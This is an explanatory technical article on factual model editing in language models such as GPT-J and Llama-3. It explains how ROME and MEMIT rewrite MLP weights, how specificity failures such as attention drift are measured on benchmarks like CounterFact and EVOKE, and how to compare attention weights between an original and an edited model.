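# Side effects of model editing on attention and internal computation in language models

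## How a factual edit changes a language model

Model editing, also called knowledge editing, changes a single fact in a trained language model without retraining it. An editor takes a request such as "the Eiffel Tower is in New York, not Paris" and calculates a small change to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If the edit succeeds, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and rewordings of that sentence with the new city. Developers would like to use edits to correct mistakes and outdated facts with little computation. Researchers also use edits as experiments. If changing a few chosen weights changes one fact and nothing else, that is some evidence about how the network stores facts.

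Editing one fact in a language model often changes other answers too. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) edited GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, to place the Eiffel Tower in New York. The edited model then tended to put the Pyramids in New York as well, and it may even give New York as the tower's colour. They call these unintended changes specificity failure. The problem is severe when the prompt mentions the edited entity, here the tower. In more than half of those test cases, the model wrongly answered with the new object from the edit, here New York. They attribute this to attention drift, in which parts of the network called attention heads give too much weight to the edited entity. Judging that explanation requires knowing which parts of the network an edit changes directly and which it can affect only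 indirectly.

Researchers represent a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object.

### Tokens, layers and attention heads

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Each token starts out as a vector, a long list of numbers. The network then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, 28 of them in GPT-J and 48 in GPT-2 XL, the older model on which much of the editing work began. Every layer has two parts, an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), and each part adds a vector of its own to what is already there:

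$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + m_i^{l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the state of token $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what attention adds and $m_i^l$ is what the MLP adds. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. A token's final state is its starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP sublayers added, so a change made in layer 5 is still in the sum at layer 28 unless a later layer cancels it. The model uses the last token's final state to compute a score for each entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

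An MLP works on one token at a time. Its first matrix expands the token's state into a longer vector of neuron activations, a nonlinear function suppresses some of them, and its second matrix maps the result back to the original size. The editing methods described below change this second matrix.

Attention is the only part of the network that moves information from one token to another. The model has to produce the city at the end of the sentence, after "located in", while the name of the tower stands at the beginning, so whatever the network knows about the tower has to travel. Each attention sublayer contains several heads, and each head has four matrices of its own: $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$. The head multiplies the state of the current token $t$ by $W_Q$ to get a query $q_t$. From the state of each token $j$ up to and including $t$ it computes a key $k_j$ with $W_K$ and a value $v_j$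 with $W_V$. The attention weight that token $t$ gives to token $j$ is the softmax of query times key:

$$A_{t,j} = \frac{\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le t}\exp\left(q_t \cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d}\right)}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, so a head that gives more to one token necessarily gives less to the others. What the head adds to the residual stream is the weighted sum of the values, mapped back to full size:

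$$\text{output}_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} A_{t,j}\, v_j$$

These formulas leave out normalisation steps and bias terms. Because the output is a sum over tokens, each token's share can be calculated separately. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) write the share of token $j$ as $W_O(A_{t,j}\,v_j)$, where $A_{t,j}$ is the attention weight the head gives to the token and $v_j$ is the token's value vector.

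### The account of recall that the editors rest on

The popular editors are based on an account of factual recall developed in 2022 and 2023. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) contributed the first half in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They scrambled the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts, restored internal values of GPT-2 XL a few at a time, and checked which restorations brought back the right answer. The middle layers stood out at the last subject token (the final word piece of the subject's name). Restoring MLP outputs there raised the probability of the right answer by 6.6 percentage points on average at the peak, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. They proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a vector that encodes the subject and add properties that the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers copies the result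 to the end of the prompt.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) explained the second half of the process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts that each model answered correctly. Their account has three steps.

In the early layers, MLPs add many of the subject's attributes to the state of its last token. Geva and colleagues projected this state onto the vocabulary and took the 50 highest-scoring words. For "Iron Man", the list included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the upper layers, close to half of the words on such lists were words Wikipedia uses in connection with the subject. Cancelling the early MLP outputs at that token in GPT-2 XL reduced this share by about 88 per cent, while cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30 per cent.

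Meanwhile, the relation ("is located in") reaches the last token of the prompt. Then, in the middle and upper layers, attention heads at the last token extract the requested attribute from the enriched subject. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in a band of those layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the rest of the prompt cut the probability by 35 to 45 per cent, and the critical layers were earlier. In 68.2 per cent of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention sublayer wrote an update to the last token whose top-scoring word was the model's eventual answer, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLPs. Just before extraction, the right answer ranked only about thousandth on average among the words scored from the subject's representation, so the heads were doing more than copying.

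The same paper found that in 30.2 per cent of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3 per cent in GPT-J, some head's own matrices already mapped the subject to the answer. Some of the model's information about the tower may therefore be stored in attention parameters, which the editors inspired by this account don't change. A successful edit also doesn't show where a fact was stored. Geva and colleagues started from a finding by Hase and others, also from 2023, that editors can change a fact by rewriting weights at places other than those where tracing located it.

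Popovič and Färber still describe the account as the canonical picture, but add that several mechanisms, spread over the subject, the relation and the last token, add up to the answer. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found a more serious exception when they repeated the experiments across 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* GPT and LLaMA models behaved as expected, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the earliest attention layers mattered more than the MLPs. Restoring those attention outputs had a large effect, but severing them had almost none, and the two tests agreed only after the researchers switched to a blunter intervention that sets outputs to zero. The Qwen result is therefore suggestive, and a reason not to assume that findings from GPT-J apply to every current model. The account is reasonably well supported for GPT-J,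 on which Wang and colleagues did most of their diagnosis.

### ROME, step by step

If a middle-layer MLP turns "this is the Eiffel Tower" into "Paris, iron, France", then changing its output for that one input should change the fact. Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), introduced in the same paper by Meng, Bau and colleagues, makes this change by editing the second matrix $W$ of a single MLP. They chose layer 18 in GPT-2 XL, while Wang and colleagues edited layer 5 in GPT-J.

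ROME treats $W$ as a memory in which the input vector is a lookup key and the output vector is the stored value. These keys and values are unrelated to those in attention.

**Computing the lookup key.** ROME runs the original model on short texts that end in the subject's name, each with a different random beginning. It averages the neuron activations that enter $W$ at the last subject token to get $k_*$. The beginnings vary because the state of "Tower" depends on what precedes it, and the edit should work in any of those contexts. Without the random beginnings, ROME's overall score on GPT-2 XL fell slightly, from 89.2 to 86.1.

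**Optimising the target vector.** Next ROME looks for the output that the layer ought to have produced, the target vector $v_*$. No weights change at this stage. ROME overrides the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, lets the rest of the network run, and adjusts $z$ by gradient descent for at most 20 steps to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z\left(o^* \mid x_j + p\right) \;+\; \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\right)$$

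$P_z$ is the model's probabilities with $z$ in place, and $P$ is those of the original model. The first term is small when the model gives a high probability to the new object $o^*$ (New York) after the prompt $p$ ("The Eiffel Tower is located in"), again with varied beginnings $x_j$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises any change in the model's predictions for a neutral prompt $p'$, "Eiffel Tower is a". Meng and colleagues added it to prevent what they call essence drift, in which the model no longer treats the tower as a tower. Beyond that one neutral prompt, the loss does not cover the tower's other relations or a second landmark named later in the text.

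**Writing the update.** Finally ROME changes $W$ so that the lookup key returns the target vector:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The numerator of $\Lambda$ is the difference between the target output $v_*$ and the layer's current output $Wk_*$. The matrix $C = KK^{\top}$ summarises the keys $K$ already stored in the layer. The full set of keys is unknown, so ROME estimates $C$ from 100,000 activation vectors that the model produces on Wikipedia text. Multiplying $k_*$ by $C^{-1}$ shrinks its components along directions common in ordinary text and leaves what is distinctive about the tower. The denominator scales the update so that $\hat{W}k_*$ equals $v_*$ exactly.

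The formula solves a constrained least-squares problem. ROME assumes that $W$ is already the least-squares fit from the old keys $K$ to their values $V$, and finds the matrix $\hat{W}$ that minimises $\|\hat{W}K - V\|$ subject to $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. Setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero and subtracting the condition that $W$ already satisfies gives $(\hat{W} - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and multiplying by $C^{-1}$ gives the update.

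"Rank-one" means that the added matrix is one column times one row, as *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) spells out. This has a consequence that matters for side effects. For any other key $k$ the edited layer returns

$$\hat{W}k = Wk + \Lambda\,\left(k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k\right)$$

The bracket is a single number that measures how much $k$ resembles the tower's key. The edit therefore shifts the layer's output for every token in the same direction, $\Lambda$. The shift is large for the tower and, if the estimate of $C$ is good, small for everything else. A question about the Louvre alone is mostly unaffected. But when a prompt names both the tower and the Louvre, the tower's state is altered at full strength, and every later layer can use it.

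### MEMIT and the other families of editor

ROME handles one fact at a time. Its successor MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes thousands at once and spreads each over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It optimises a target for the whole state of the last subject token at the top of that range, then works upwards from layer 3. The MLP in layer 3 takes on a sixth of the gap between the present state and the target. MEMIT then runs the model again, because the first change has altered everything above it, and gives layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 takes the rest. The update at each layer is

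$$\Delta = R\,K_1^{\top}\left(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

with the new lookup keys in $K_1$, the missing outputs in $R$, and in $C_0$ the same kind of Wikipedia statistic as ROME's $C$, multiplied by a factor that sets how strongly old memories resist new ones. Unlike ROME, MEMIT doesn't insist on an exact hit. It minimises the total error over old and new associations together, and for a single fact the formula reduces to ROME's update scaled down somewhat. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, MEMIT's model gave the new answer in 96.7 per cent of cases, and ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, in 21.0 per cent.

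ROME and MEMIT are known as locate-then-edit methods. In *Causal Path Alignment*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) divide the procedure into two steps, finding a target vector and then solving a least-squares problem to write it into the weights. They argue that most of the problems arise in the first step. PMET, a closely related method, optimises an attention output and an MLP output together but writes only the MLP part into the weights.

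Meta-learning editors instead train a second network to do the editing. *MetaKE* (2026) describes one of these, MEND, as using small auxiliary networks to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a targeted weight update. Each edit is then fast, but the auxiliary networks need hours or days of training first. Memory-based editors leave the original weights alone. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) explains that one such editor, SERAC, keeps a list of edits, uses a classifier to decide whether a question falls under one of them, and if so passes the question to a second model. *SUIT* (2025) points out that with this approach, storage and lookup time grow with the number of edits. Plain fine-tuning on the new fact remains the usual baseline. Researchers are still working on all of these approaches; *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) compares new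 locate-then-edit methods for long series of edits with RLEdit, a descendant of MEND that uses reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues also found specificity failure in MEND and in a memory-based editor, but their explanation of its cause is based on ROME applied to GPT-J. The discussion of attention below applies to ROME and MEMIT, for which we know exactly which weights changed.

### What the edit leaves untouched

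Neither ROME nor MEMIT changes any attention matrix, but Meng and colleagues also tested an attention edit. In GPT-2 XL, they fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of every head in layer 33 to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then completed the original sentence with "Rome", but when asked what the Eiffel Tower is, it still called it "a symbol of France". The model edited with ROME, which changes MLP weights, called it the symbol of Rome. In this example, only the MLP edit carried over to a differently worded prompt.

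The edit rewrites MLP weights and leaves $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$ unchanged. Given the same prompt, the edited and original models therefore have identical attention weights up to and including the first edited layer. In later layers the attention weights can differ, but only because the heads receive different inputs. Nearly all of this difference comes through the state of the last subject token, $h_s$. A head computes that token's key as $W_K h_s$ and its value as $W_V h_s$, so a change in $h_s$ generally alters both. There are also smaller effects. If the new key matches the last token's query better, the subject's attention weight rises and the total weight on the other tokens falls, since the weights sum to one. Once the last token has absorbed altered information, its queries in later layers change too. The edited MLP also slightly changes the states of all other tokens, which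 contributes a little.

The editor needs the value to change: on the standard account, heads that already attend to "Tower" should now pick up New York there instead of Paris. It has no stated need for the key to change, but one vector feeds both matrices, and the search for the target vector is free to exploit either. Write $A$ and $v$ for the weight and value of the subject token in the original model, and $A'$ and $v'$ for those in the edited one. The change in what a head collects from the subject then splits into three parts:

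$$A'v' - Av = (A' - A)\,v \;+\; A\,(v' - v) \;+\; (A' - A)(v' - v)$$

The first part is a change in attention alone, the second is new content weighted by the old attention, and the third requires changes in both. Wang and colleagues describe attention drift as the change from $A$ to $A'$. An edited model could also put the Pyramids in New York through the second part alone, with every attention weight unchanged.

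## Testing which answers an edit has broken

Whether the disturbance travels through attention, through new content or through both, the user of an edited model sees a wrong answer to a question that had nothing to do with the edit. To count such errors, researchers put a fixed set of prompts to the model before and after the edit. Wang and colleagues run five tests. For the Eiffel Tower, moved from Paris to New York, the prompts are these:

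| Test | Prompt | Answer that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Edit success | Eiffel Tower is located in | New York |
| Paraphrase | Eiffel Tower stands in | New York |
| Neighbouring subject | The Louvre Museum is located in | Paris |
| Relation test | The color of Eiffel Tower is | its real colour |
| Distraction test | Eiffel Tower is located in New York. The Louvre Museum is located in | Paris |

The first two rows check that the edit worked. Meng and colleagues introduced them, along with the neighbour test, in CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements for editors to write into a model. They chose neighbours that share the edited fact's original object. The Louvre, for example, is in Paris, the tower's location before the edit, so an edit that changed what the model associates with Paris should also change its answer about the Louvre. Of the three tests for side effects, ROME is most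 likely to pass this one, because the Louvre prompt doesn't mention the tower, while the relation and distraction prompts do.

### How the scoring works

On the last three tests, the model passes an item if

$$P(o_{\text{true}} \mid \text{prompt}) > P(o_{\text{edit}} \mid \text{prompt})$$

where $o_{\text{true}}$ is the right answer and $o_{\text{edit}}$ is the new object, here New York. The first two tests reverse the inequality, with the old object, Paris, as $o_{\text{true}}$. The score is the percentage of items passed. Wang and colleagues also report the average probability of each answer.

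The rule compares only two candidate answers out of the whole vocabulary. Before any edit, GPT-J passes 82.4 per cent of the neighbour items but gives the right answer an average probability of only 6.2 per cent. A model passes as long as it ranks Paris above New York, even if it is about to write that the Louvre is located in "the heart of the city".

Editors can score much lower when judged by generated text than by probability. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) reports both scores for editors that had made 1,000 edits. In generated text, an edit counted as successful only if the new object appeared within 50 tokens and the old one did not. MEND scored 51.5 per cent by probability and 1.8 per cent by text. IKE, which works through the prompt alone, scored 68.8 and 0.4 per cent. One way this happens is that the model gives a third answer, which the probability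 test misses because it compares only the old and new objects. For example, after Wang and colleagues used ROME to change Irma Boom's language from Dutch to French in GPT-J, the edited model completed "Irma Boom's mother tongue is" with "English".

Many evaluations test answers of several tokens with teacher forcing, which *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) defines as predicting each token with the correct earlier tokens already filled in. In ordinary use, a model has to continue from the tokens it has already generated. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), every editor scored lower without teacher forcing, and the weaker ones lost the most.

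Requiring an exact match, by contrast, is too strict. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) notes that it counts synonyms and differences of format as errors. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, measured how often this happens. They put 2,000 questions from ZsRE, a question-answering dataset, to an unedited Llama-3 model and had a second model judge the answers. Even when Llama-3 answered correctly, its top choice matched the dataset's exact wording only 0.5 per cent of the time. Token-by-token scoring with teacher forcing was too lenient, giving 37.6 per cent on questions that the model got wrong. Teacher forcing supplies the earlier words of the correct answer, and a model given "Massachusetts" can easily predict "Institute of Technology" regardless of the question.

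The two-candidate comparison misses damage that makes the model give a third answer, and it can record a failure that would never appear in the model's text. The average probabilities help with the second problem, because the model will often write a wrong answer that has a probability of 50 per cent.

### ROME on GPT-J, and four other models

Wang and colleagues assembled 1,683 facts, half from CounterFact and half from a dataset about popular Wikipedia subjects that comes with questions about their other attributes. They tested one edit at a time, so the scores don't include damage that builds up over a series. Such damage is real: Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, found that a second edit to the same subject can spoil the first. The models were GPT-J, Llama-3 8B, GPT-NeoX 20B, Llama-2 13B and TinyLlama 1.1B. These are the main results for the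 first three, in per cent:

| Model | Editor | Neighbour | Relation | Distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | none | 82.4 | 79.7 | 62.0 |
| | ROME | 80.3 | 11.9 | 30.4 |
| | MEMIT | 81.4 | 25.8 | 38.0 |
| | PMET | 81.5 | 27.7 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3 8B | none | 87.2 | 92.7 | 64.3 |
| | ROME | 82.2 | 29.4 | 52.2 |
| | MEMIT | 82.5 | 17.4 | 30.6 |
| | PMET | 81.1 | 19.8 | 32.1 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | none | 80.6 | 83.8 | 58.3 |
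| | ROME | 72.7 | 15.1 | 8.8 |
| | MEMIT | 77.5 | 35.2 | 16.2 |
| | PMET | 74.2 | 12.3 | 7.4 |

On GPT-J, ROME scores 99.9 per cent for edit success and 99.6 for paraphrases. The neighbour score drops by only about two points, but the relation score drops by 68. The 95 per cent confidence intervals extend at most about two points either way, so sampling error can't explain a gap of this size. At least 68 of every 100 relation items must have gone from pass to fail, and more if the edit turned some failures into passes. The margins are also wide. On the relation test, the edited model gives the new object an average probability of 48.4 per cent and the right answer 3.3 per cent. On the distraction test, the averages are 24.9 and 10.5 per cent.

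The older tests showed almost none of this. Meng and colleagues summarised an editor's performance by the harmonic mean of its edit success, paraphrase and neighbour scores, which is about 92 for ROME on GPT-J. Wang and colleagues also included the relation and distraction scores and got a mean of 33.6. That is slightly below the 34.4 of the unedited model, which hasn't learned the new facts.

Relation scores collapse in all five models, but the drop in distraction scores varies much more. ROME lowers the distraction score by about 50 points in GPT-NeoX and 32 in GPT-J, but by only 12 in Llama-3, 9 in TinyLlama and 7 in Llama-2 13B. MEMIT lowers the Llama models' scores more than ROME does, with Llama-3 falling from 64.3 to 30.6. GPT-J, the source of most of the evidence about attention, is therefore an unusually bad case for ROME on the distraction test, though not on the relation test.

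Editing does not always make a model worse at other questions. When Wang and colleagues put the edited sentence in front of questions from PIQA, a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-J scored 74.1 per cent before ROME edits and 74.4 after. Scores fell for some other combinations of model and editing method, including GPT-NeoX edited with PMET, which dropped from 76.5 to 64.7 per cent.

MEMIT's figures are best taken from the paper's main results table, the one with confidence intervals. The opening table for GPT-J and the detailed table in the appendix both list MEMIT's Llama-3 scores in the GPT-J row, giving 17.4 for the relation test and 30.6 for the distraction test instead of 25.8 and 38.0. The average probabilities in that row also look wrong for GPT-J, because they would mean that editing had raised the probability of the right neighbour answer from 6.2 to 10.4 per cent.

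### The distraction test and its baseline

The distraction test came before the attention explanation. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The researchers called such edits "loud facts". To measure the effect, they built CounterFact+ by putting the edited statement in front of each of CounterFact's neighbour prompts. One item reads "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is", and the right answer is still French.

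With the extra sentence, ROME's score on GPT-J fell from 0.79 to 0.33 and MEMIT's from 0.82 to 0.40. Constrained fine-tuning, a simple baseline that limits how much each weight can change, did no better than the others on the plain prompts but scored highest on the new ones, at 0.54. However, its edits hold up much less well when the wording changes, so its higher score may partly reflect weaker edits.

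They noticed as well that a loud edit raises related words such as "Vatican", which a comparison of two answers can't register. They therefore added a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities $P$ of the original model and $P^*$ of the edited one:

$$\sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero if the edit changed nothing. For ROME on GPT-J, the sum was about five times as large with the extra sentence as without it, and for MEMIT it was about eleven times as large.

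The score of the unedited GPT-J also fell, from 0.83 to 0.63, which editing can't explain. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues attribute this drop to the prompts themselves, possibly to recency bias (the tendency of language models to repeat recent text). A distraction prompt contains the wrong answer in a sentence of nearly the same form as the one the model must complete.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, ran the same 10,310 prompts with and without the added sentence. In unedited GPT-J, the sentence raised the average probability of the wrong answer from 0.3 to 4.6 per cent and that of the right answer from 9.4 to 17.1 per cent. The sentence seems to indicate what sort of word should come next, which makes both answers more likely, but it raises the probability of the wrong answer, which it names, by a much larger factor.

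This is why the distraction test must also be run on the unedited model. Edited GPT-J fails about 70 per cent of the items, but unedited GPT-J fails 38 per cent, so the edit accounts for only 32 points. On some material the difference almost disappears. Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on 2,532 records from ZsRE and a set of recent Wikipedia facts. ROME's distraction score was 31.8 per cent, close to that of edited GPT-J, but the unedited model scored only 35.4 per cent. On the relation test, the score on the same data still fell from 68.2 to 18.8 per cent.

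Generated passages can mislead in the same way. In one example, an edit changed the footballer Vicente Engonga's position from midfielder to goaltender. The prompt included this false claim and then named another player, Radoslaw Kaluzny. The edited model described Kaluzny as a former goaltender. Unedited GPT-J described him as a coach, but it too was soon writing about goalkeepers.

The relation test avoids this confusion. The prompt "The color of Eiffel Tower is" doesn't contain the words "New York", so the model can't copy them and has to get them from its edited weights.

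### EVOKE and overfitted edits

Zhang and colleagues suspected that editing methods teach a model to produce the new object whenever a prompt resembles the edit, a failure they call editing overfit. They built the EVOKE benchmark to test for it, with 1,489 edits and six tasks. One edit changes the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia. The edited model should still answer that Hughes was a musician and that Max Mosley comes from London. A multi-hop question combines the new fact with another by asking what famous food is associated with the city Hughes comes from, and the correct answer is now cheesesteaks.

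The labels in EVOKE are easy to misread. Its "subject specificity" task keeps the subject and changes the relation, so it corresponds to the relation test above, while its "relation specificity" task is the neighbour test. A high "editing overfit score" is good, because it gives the share of items on which the right answer beats the new object. For GPT-J the scores are:

| Test | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
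|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 84.3 | 79.6 | 82.1 |
| Relation | 80.4 | 6.8 | 17.7 |
| Distraction | 64.8 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| Multi-hop | 94.2 | 34.9 | 50.5 |

The relation result comes from only 458 prompts, but Wang and colleagues used a different dataset for theirs, and the collapse is just as severe. The distraction result is less independent because both teams used CounterFact. In Llama-2 7B, ROME again did less damage on the distraction test, lowering the score from 58.4 to 46.7.

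On the multi-hop questions, ROME edits raised the average probability GPT-J gave the right answer from 5.2 to 18.0 per cent, but they raised that of the new object, Philadelphia in the example, from 0.3 to 41 per cent. The edit does carry some of its consequences over to the second step, but the model often favours the new object over the right answer. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) adopts EVOKE partly because its multi-hop items are full questions, whereas some other datasets use long, unnatural sentence openings designed to make the answer the next word.

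Comparing editors helps show what the model has overfitted to. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new fact cut the neighbour score from 84.3 to 9.7, so the model also gave the new object for other subjects when the prompt had the same relation. ROME and MEMIT left that score nearly intact but failed when the subject reappeared. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these two editors tie the new object to the subject almost regardless of the question. The scores fit that conclusion, but a behavioural test can't establish whether the link comes from the subject's altered state alone or from how attention handles it.

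### Negated and true-or-false questions

If an edit ties English to Danielle Darrieux regardless of what the sentence says about her, adding "not" to the sentence should make little difference to the output. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this with nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and PMET, on Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, so their scores, unlike those of Wang and colleagues, may include accumulated damage. They edited the models with either "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English" or the same sentence with "is not", tested them with each form, and counted how often the output exactly matched "English".

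After MEMIT edited Llama-3 with CounterFact facts, such as that a woman's language was English, the model gave the edited answer to 98.2 per cent of ordinary prompts. It also gave that answer to 69.4 per cent of negated prompts, for which it was wrong. When the edit itself was negated, stating for example that her language was not English, the model still answered "English" to ordinary prompts in 81.5 per cent of cases.

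Liu and colleagues' figures are more mixed than their description of this as a collapse of all nine methods on all four datasets. On the Wikipedia-based dataset, Llama-3 models edited with the nine methods repeated the new object after a negated prompt in only 4 to 8 per cent of cases, although negated edits still went wrong there far more often. The results also depend heavily on the scoring rule. On the same negated prompts after MEMIT edits, the new object was more probable than the old one in 80.3 per cent of cases, but the model output it in 6.2 per cent.

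The larger problem is that they didn't test the unedited models on negated prompts. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) ran such a test on eight models. When a model correctly answered a question such as "What is the capital of Spain?", the researchers inserted a "not" into the question. The models repeated their answer in 37 to 71 per cent of cases. Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the edited model, had the highest rate, and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer in about 40 per cent of cases. The questions and scoring differ, so these figures are only roughly comparable with MEMIT's 69.4 per cent, but the model's normal trouble with negation could account for much of that number. Yoon and colleagues also found that models repeat an answer more often when they are more confident of it, and editing methods drive the probability of the new object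 close to 100 per cent. A fair baseline would therefore use true facts that the unedited model predicts with similar confidence.

The negated edits are harder to explain this way, because an unedited model wouldn't be expected to call Darrieux's language English. The editing methods make their change at the last token of her name. In this kind of model, later tokens can't affect the computation at earlier ones, so the lookup key is the same with or without the "not". Only the search for the target vector can take the "not" into account, and the easiest vector to find that produces "English" after "is not" apparently also produces it after "is".

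In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested whether the edited model would judge the new fact to be true. With MEMIT on Llama-3 and CounterFact, it did so in 64.6 per cent of cases, although it completed the sentence with the new fact in 98.2 per cent. On Qwen2.5 the figures were 37.3 and 93.4 per cent. This is the opposite of a spillover, since the new fact fails to appear where it should. The size of the gap is uncertain, though. They left out items that the model called true both before and after the edit, because the edit can't have caused those answers, but they kept items that went from true to false. This removes passes but no failures, which lowers the measured accuracy.

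### Which changes count as errors

Some answers should change along with the edit. If an edit moves a tower from France to New York, a model that still places it in France has been edited badly. Wang and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes Carl Bosch's citizenship from German to Canadian. A model that then infers he was born in Canada may simply be consistent, so they don't want to count that as a failure. His gender, however, should stay the same.

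To separate the two, they showed GPT-4 each edit together with each test prompt and kept the prompts that it judged unrelated. For neighbours, they told it to treat people who work in the same field as unrelated unless they have collaborated or interacted directly. The paper doesn't report how often people would agree with GPT-4's judgments, and among the borderline prompts it surely kept some that were related and dropped some that weren't.

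This is unlikely to matter much for the relation test. An item fails only when the new object scores higher than the right answer, and for most questions the new object is the wrong sort of thing, such as New York when the question asks for a colour. Items are doubtful only where the new object could be a sensible answer, as Canada could be for a birthplace. These would have to make up most of the dataset to account for a fall of 68 points. EVOKE avoids the problem by using test questions whose right answers have no connection to the new object. It tests the consequences that should follow from an edit separately, in its multi-hop task.

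A test question is also of little use for judging an edit if the model never knew the answer. In the ZsRE sample that Liu and colleagues checked for their 2026 paper, unedited Llama-3 agreed with the dataset on only about a third of the questions used to test for side effects. They propose ignoring the dataset's answers and measuring how far the edited model's predictions have moved from the original model's, most simply with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This works even when the model never knew the answer, and it also detects third answers like "English" for Irma Boom. But it counts every justified change as damage, so someone still has to decide which prompts the edit should not have affected.

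## Measuring what has changed inside the model

The tests above record an edited model's answers, but the same wrong answer could have several causes. To look for the cause, researchers run the original and edited models on the same prompt and compare their internal values.

### Running both models on one prompt

The researcher splits the prompt into tokens, passes it through each model once, and stores the attention weights and the hidden states (the token states $h_i^l$ in the residual stream) at every layer. Neither model should generate text at this stage, because once one outputs "New York" and the other "Paris", they no longer process the same input. The last row of each head's attention weights is the most useful part to keep, because it shows how the last token of the prompt divides its attention, and the model predicts the answer from that token. Some fast implementations of attention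 never store the weights, so the researcher may need to switch to a slower one.

The attention weights should match up to and including the first edited layer. If they differ in any of these layers, the set-up has a fault, such as a stray space in one prompt or a difference in numerical precision.

### Comparing two rows of attention weights

A row of attention weights sums to 1, so researchers can compare two rows as if they were probability distributions. Wang and colleagues do this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues applied to next-token probabilities. If $A_j$ is the weight on token $j$ in the original model and $A'_j$ the weight in the edited one, the divergence is

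$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(A \,\|\, A') = \sum_j A_j \log\frac{A_j}{A'_j}$$

Take a prompt of four tokens in which a head's query–key scores are 1 for the subject and 0 for the other three. The softmax gives the subject a weight of $e/(e+3) = 0.48$ and each other token 0.17. Now suppose an edit raises the subject's score to 3. Its weight becomes $e^3/(e^3+3) = 0.87$, and the others fall to 0.04 each. The divergence is

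$$0.475\,\ln\frac{0.475}{0.870} + 3 \times 0.175\,\ln\frac{0.175}{0.043} \approx -0.29 + 0.73 = 0.44$$

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The subject's own term is negative, and the positive part comes entirely from the three tokens that lost attention.

The divergence is positive for any change, so it can't show which way the attention moved. If the subject's score had fallen from 1 to −1, its weight would have dropped to 0.11 and the divergence would be 0.42, almost the same as the 0.44 in the original example. The divergence also depends on the order of the two models, and swapping them in the original example gives 0.34.

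Testing specifically for over-attention requires the signed change in the weight on the last subject token, $A'_s - A_s$, which is +0.39 in the example. This measure ignores how weight shifts among the other tokens, but it shows whether a head attends more or less to the subject after the edit.

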